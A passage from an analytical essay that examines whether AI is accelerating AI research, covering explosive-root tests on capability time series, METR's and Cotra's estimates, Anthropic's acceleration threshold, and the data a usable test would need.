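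METR also had evidence about causes, which no time-series test on a single measure can provide. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because of the redactions.

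Does the speed-up feed on itself? Working backwards from the doubled pace, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double overall progress, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and researchers' work is only one source of better algorithms. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the figure at about 12. As good ideas become harder to find, AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

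By this argument, a straight line after a bend could mean that feedback from AI to research is strengthening while diminishing returns hold the growth rate constant. A unit root in the log would then not rule out AI-driven research or a later acceleration. But Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year requires the gains to compound faster than ideas become harder to find, and a single change in slope doesn't show that they do.

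Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra describes it, does not require an explosive root either. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and plausibly attribute the change to AI. Faster exponential growth could meet both conditions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. For decisions based on such thresholds, the current growth rate and its cause matter more than whether the root exceeds 1.

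### Data that would make the test usable

A usable explosive-root test would need better data and a stricter design:

1. **Regular measurements.** Companies would give evaluators access to their best internal models every month, including models that set no record. Five years of monthly data would allow windows of about 14 months.
2. **A consistent scale.** Evaluators would run old and new models on overlapping task suites and publish the uncertainty in each score. They would repeat the test on a second capability index to check that the result did not depend on one scale.
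3. **Separate companies.** Analysts would test each company's models as well as the overall frontier, so that a change of leader could not pass for acceleration.
4. **Suitable critical values.** The simulated series would have the same drift, spacing, measurement errors and selection rules as the real data. The critical value would cover the largest statistic from all windows and test dates.
5. **Choices made in advance.** Analysts would publish the measure, the minimum window and the number of past changes before seeing the data. They would also commit to a second test after any bend, and to a minimum period for which an acceleration must last.
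6. **Records of the inputs.** Companies would report computing power, staffing and the time each new generation of models takes, which would help to separate a temporary surge in investment from feedback between AI and research.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet without the companies' cooperation. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks have come from AI companies themselves.

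More frequent measurements would help mainly by averaging out measurement error. They would do little about randomness in progress itself, because splitting the same three years into shorter periods leaves less growth in each one. In the example, the test would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of growth halfway through, if each step had the same drift and noise. Reducing the standard deviation of the steps from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance to about 97% with 26 models, though some of that noise is real variation between models.

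Other series may suit the test better than time horizons. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. Such records can go back further than large language models and do not require timing people on tasks that take weeks. But they depend on how many people are searching and how quickly they publish, so a backlog of AI-assisted discoveries could produce a temporary surge.
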